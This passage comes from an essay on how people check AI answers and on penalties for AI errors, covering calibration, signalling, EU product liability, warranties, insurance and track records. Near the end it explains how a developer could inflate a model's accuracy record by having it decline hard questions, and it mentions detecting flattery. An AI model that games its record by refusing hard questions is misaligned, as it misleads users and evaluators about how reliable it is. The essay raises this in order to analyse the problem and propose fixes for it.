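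The longer the nurse checks without finding an error, the less likely it is that one remains, and at some point another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's model, a draft with a 10% chance of error is worth checking for about 12 minutes, and one with a 1% chance for less than a minute. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better model saves checking time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through, until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile at all. Making answers easier to check does reduce the errors that get through. These exact results depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors.

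In the dosing example, a 4% chance of error remains after the citation is confirmed. That is well above 0.85%, and a wrong dose could do far more harm than the loss of 600 minutes, so the nurse should look up the dose. If the answer were for a staff room notice and a mistake would waste only 20 minutes, checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of error were above 50%.

People lose more by trusting a model too much than by trusting it too little. With Lijo's numbers, someone who underestimates a model's error rate tenfold can lose 33.5 minutes per task, including losses from missed errors, while someone who overestimates it tenfold loses 7. A user would also have to check about 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is low enough to stop checking.

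Lijo tested how too much trust affects an AI reviewer that checked business briefs containing nine figures each. When told that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it actually did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment used one model with explicit costs, so it provides only indirect evidence about people.

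Models' stated confidence can help reviewers decide which outputs to check. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on document tasks from financial services and calculated how much output a person would have to review to keep errors below 1%. Without stated confidence, the figure was 100%, because reviewers had nothing to sort by. When the models cited passages and stated their confidence, it fell to 49%, and errors stayed below 1% on new cases in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the models check their own work reduced the share to 44%, but errors stayed below 1% in only 16 set-ups. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. When models summarised real filings, the AUROC of their confidence was only 0.52, little better than chance, so it would hardly have helped reviewers choose what to check.

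### When penalties make free words honest

Writing "95% sure" takes no effort, but being wrong afterwards can bring a penalty. In *How online misinformation works*, Marsili (2025) distinguishes the resources needed to produce a signal from the penalties that can follow it. Some sparrows have a patch of feathers that signals fighting ability. The patch takes little energy to grow, but other birds harass or exclude sparrows whose patch turns out to be misleading. People similarly trust known liars less and warn others about them.

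The penalty has to be large enough to offset the gain. Suppose a false claim gains the sender 1, and checkers catch 10% of false claims. A sender who is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty. A false claim then earns 0.9 on average and costs a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty must be more than 9. (If the sender keeps the gain even when caught, it must be more than 10.)

| Share of false claims caught | Penalty needed for each 1 gained |
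|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 45%, as when checking 5 of 20 citations | 1.2 |
| 76%, as when checking 10 of 20 | 0.3 |

More checking can therefore replace heavier penalties. If checkers wrongly penalise 1% of true claims, a penalty above 99 would deter true claims as well as false ones. Spence's condition applies again here, with both a lower and an upper limit on the penalty.

Even an honest claim to be 95% sure will sometimes be wrong, so a fair penalty should depend on the stated confidence, as it does when models are trained with scoring rules. Marsili describes reputation as working roughly this way, with a confident claim persuading more people than a hedged one but harming the speaker's reputation more if it is false.

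### Who can pay

After training ends, a model loses nothing when it makes an error. Marsili argues that reputation doesn't keep language models honest as it does people, but adds that developers do care about their reputations. A penalty after deployment can work only on people or companies that can prevent such errors, by improving the next model or by checking answers before using them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What has to happen first |
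|---|---|---|
| Professional sanction | The professional who relied on the answer | A court or regulator notices the error |
| Developer liability | The company that made or sold the system | An injured person proves the harm and its cause |
| Warranty | The seller, under its own promise | The buyer shows that a covered failure occurred |
| Insurance | The insurer, then the policyholder through premiums | Somebody makes a covered claim |
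| Public track record | The developer, through lost customers | Somebody grades many answers, and buyers look |

Professional sanctions fall on someone who can check the answer. But the $2,500 fine in the Delaware case would be a weak deterrent by itself. If courts caught 10% of such errors, the fine would deter a lawyer only if skipping the check saved less than about $280. Damage to the lawyer's reputation is probably the heavier penalty. Sanctions also don't reach the developer, and they can't apply to a patient who asks a chatbot directly, because the patient has no professional licence.

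Developer liability is about to expand in Europe. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes EU rules from 1985, last updated in 2024. From 9 December 2026, they will cover software, including AI, and a company that sells it will be liable for harm from defects even if it wasn't at fault. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that a company that still controls its software can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates. Countries have to write the rules into national law, and five days before the deadline Austria's government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament.

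The rules leave many wrong answers uncovered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. It gives the example of JPMorgan, whose customers bear its AI agent's losses. A patient injured by a wrong dose may have a claim, though it could be harder to prove that a chatbot is defective because of one false sentence than to prove that an exploding charger is defective.

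The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. They want AI companies to be held responsible for harm, as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

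A warranty is a penalty that a seller accepts voluntarily, and it can be an honest signal. Suppose a seller promises $50 for every wrong answer a customer reports. If customers notice every error, the promise costs 50 cents per answer for a model that is wrong 1% of the time and $5 for one that is wrong 10% of the time. If the promise lets the seller charge $2 more per answer, only the better model's seller gains from making it. But if customers notice only one error in ten, the costs fall to 5 cents and 50 cents, and both sellers gain from making it. Warranties therefore work better for errors that customers can easily see, such as a dead link, than for errors they may miss, such as a subtly wrong dose.

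### Insurance and its gaps

Insurance spreads the cost of rare errors. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues that when AI legal advice goes wrong, a few users now bear the full cost, so developers have less reason to improve. Insurance could compensate those users, and premiums that fall as accuracy rises would reward better systems.

Insurance rewards developers for being careful only if premiums reflect their error rates. Suppose two developers each sell 100,000 answers a year, and each harmful error costs $1,000. If 0.1% of one developer's answers cause harm and 0.3% of the other's do, the expected annual losses are $100,000 and $300,000. An insurer that charges each of them $200,000 removes the reward. Economists call the resulting carelessness moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines how insurers can overcome it and favours a narrow,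 deep insurance requirement for the most advanced AI over a broad, shallow one.

Many insurers have so far tried to avoid AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that US insurers can add to business liability policies. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes.

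An insurer may exclude AI because it lacks the data to set a price, not because it considers AI unreliable. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. An insurer can't learn much from that about the cost of wrong answers in a hospital.

### Do penalties reduce errors?

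There is little direct evidence that any of these arrangements makes AI answers more accurate. Charlotin's count of court cases has fallen, but he attributes this mostly to better models and tools, so the fall is weak evidence that fines work. Europe's new product rules haven't taken effect yet.

The evidence about people is somewhat encouraging. Marsili cites experiments in which rewarding social media users for accuracy led them to share a higher proportion of true headlines, even after the rewards stopped. Misinformation also fell after Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts in 2021, but the removals followed the riot at the US Capitol, and researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of the two.

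Cyber insurance is less encouraging. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurance will develop the same way, with premiums tied to safety practices. But it also cites work showing that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security measures reduce losses, despite increasingly detailed questionnaires. AI insurers could have an advantage if they can test a model on thousands of questions, which is easier than testing a company's defences against future attackers.

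### Small developers and shared blame

Heavy penalties favour companies that can pay them. A developer with assets of 5 can't pay a penalty of 9, so the threat deters it less than it should. A penalty of 5 would be enough only if checkers caught at least one false claim in six. Requiring every developer to hold insurance would solve this but could shut small developers out of the market, especially while insurers are excluding AI from their coverage. Januschewsky, who is about to test a first app with outside users, argues that product liability matters more than the AI Act for small firms that build software.

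*Operational Agency* replies to the worry about innovation by arguing that unclear law and public distrust after major failures deter developers more than clear standards do. This is plausible for a company that can afford lawyers and insurance. A one-person business might understand the standard perfectly and still be unable to bear the risk.

Blame is also hard to assign. A wrong dose could come from the model, the hospital software that shortened the patient's record, an outdated article or the nurse's own question. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses this problem with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new liability rules. Splitting the penalty can defeat its purpose. If three companies share a penalty of 12 equally, the one that could have prevented the error pays only 4, less than the required 9. Keeping a record of the question,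 the model version and the retrieved documents would make it easier to find out who could have prevented the error.

### Track records and how to game them

A public track record can penalise a developer without a court, even for errors too small to sue over. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes using AI to score the past statements of public figures and organisations, at an estimated cost of a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. For AI systems, it proposes public tests of properties such as calibration and resistance to flattery. To detect flattery, a tester could ask the same question twice, changing which answer would please the user.

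Reputation deters a developer from making false claims only if the developer has something to lose. If its future sales are worth 20 times what it gains from a false claim, the risk of losing them is enough to deter it even when customers catch only 10% of false claims. A seller who can start again under another name loses much less. Marsili describes a network of more than 400 fake news websites that could keep operating when readers stopped trusting one of them. Requiring every seller to build a record before anyone trusts it would prevent this, but it would also hold back honest newcomers, as the shift to relying on work histories may have done on Freelancer.com.

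A developer can also improve its record without improving its model. Suppose a model answers 90 easy questions correctly and gets 5 of 10 hard ones right. Its record is 95%, although it gets half the hard questions wrong, and those are where people most need help. Declining the hard questions would raise the record to 100%. Forethought recognises that scoring can reward people for saying only dull, safe things or for deleting old mistakes, and suggests tracking who does so. It also suggests changing the tests periodically, so that developers can't train their models to pass a fixed set. A hospital could run its own tests, drawing new questions at random from those its nurses ask and reporting the results for hard and easy questions separately.
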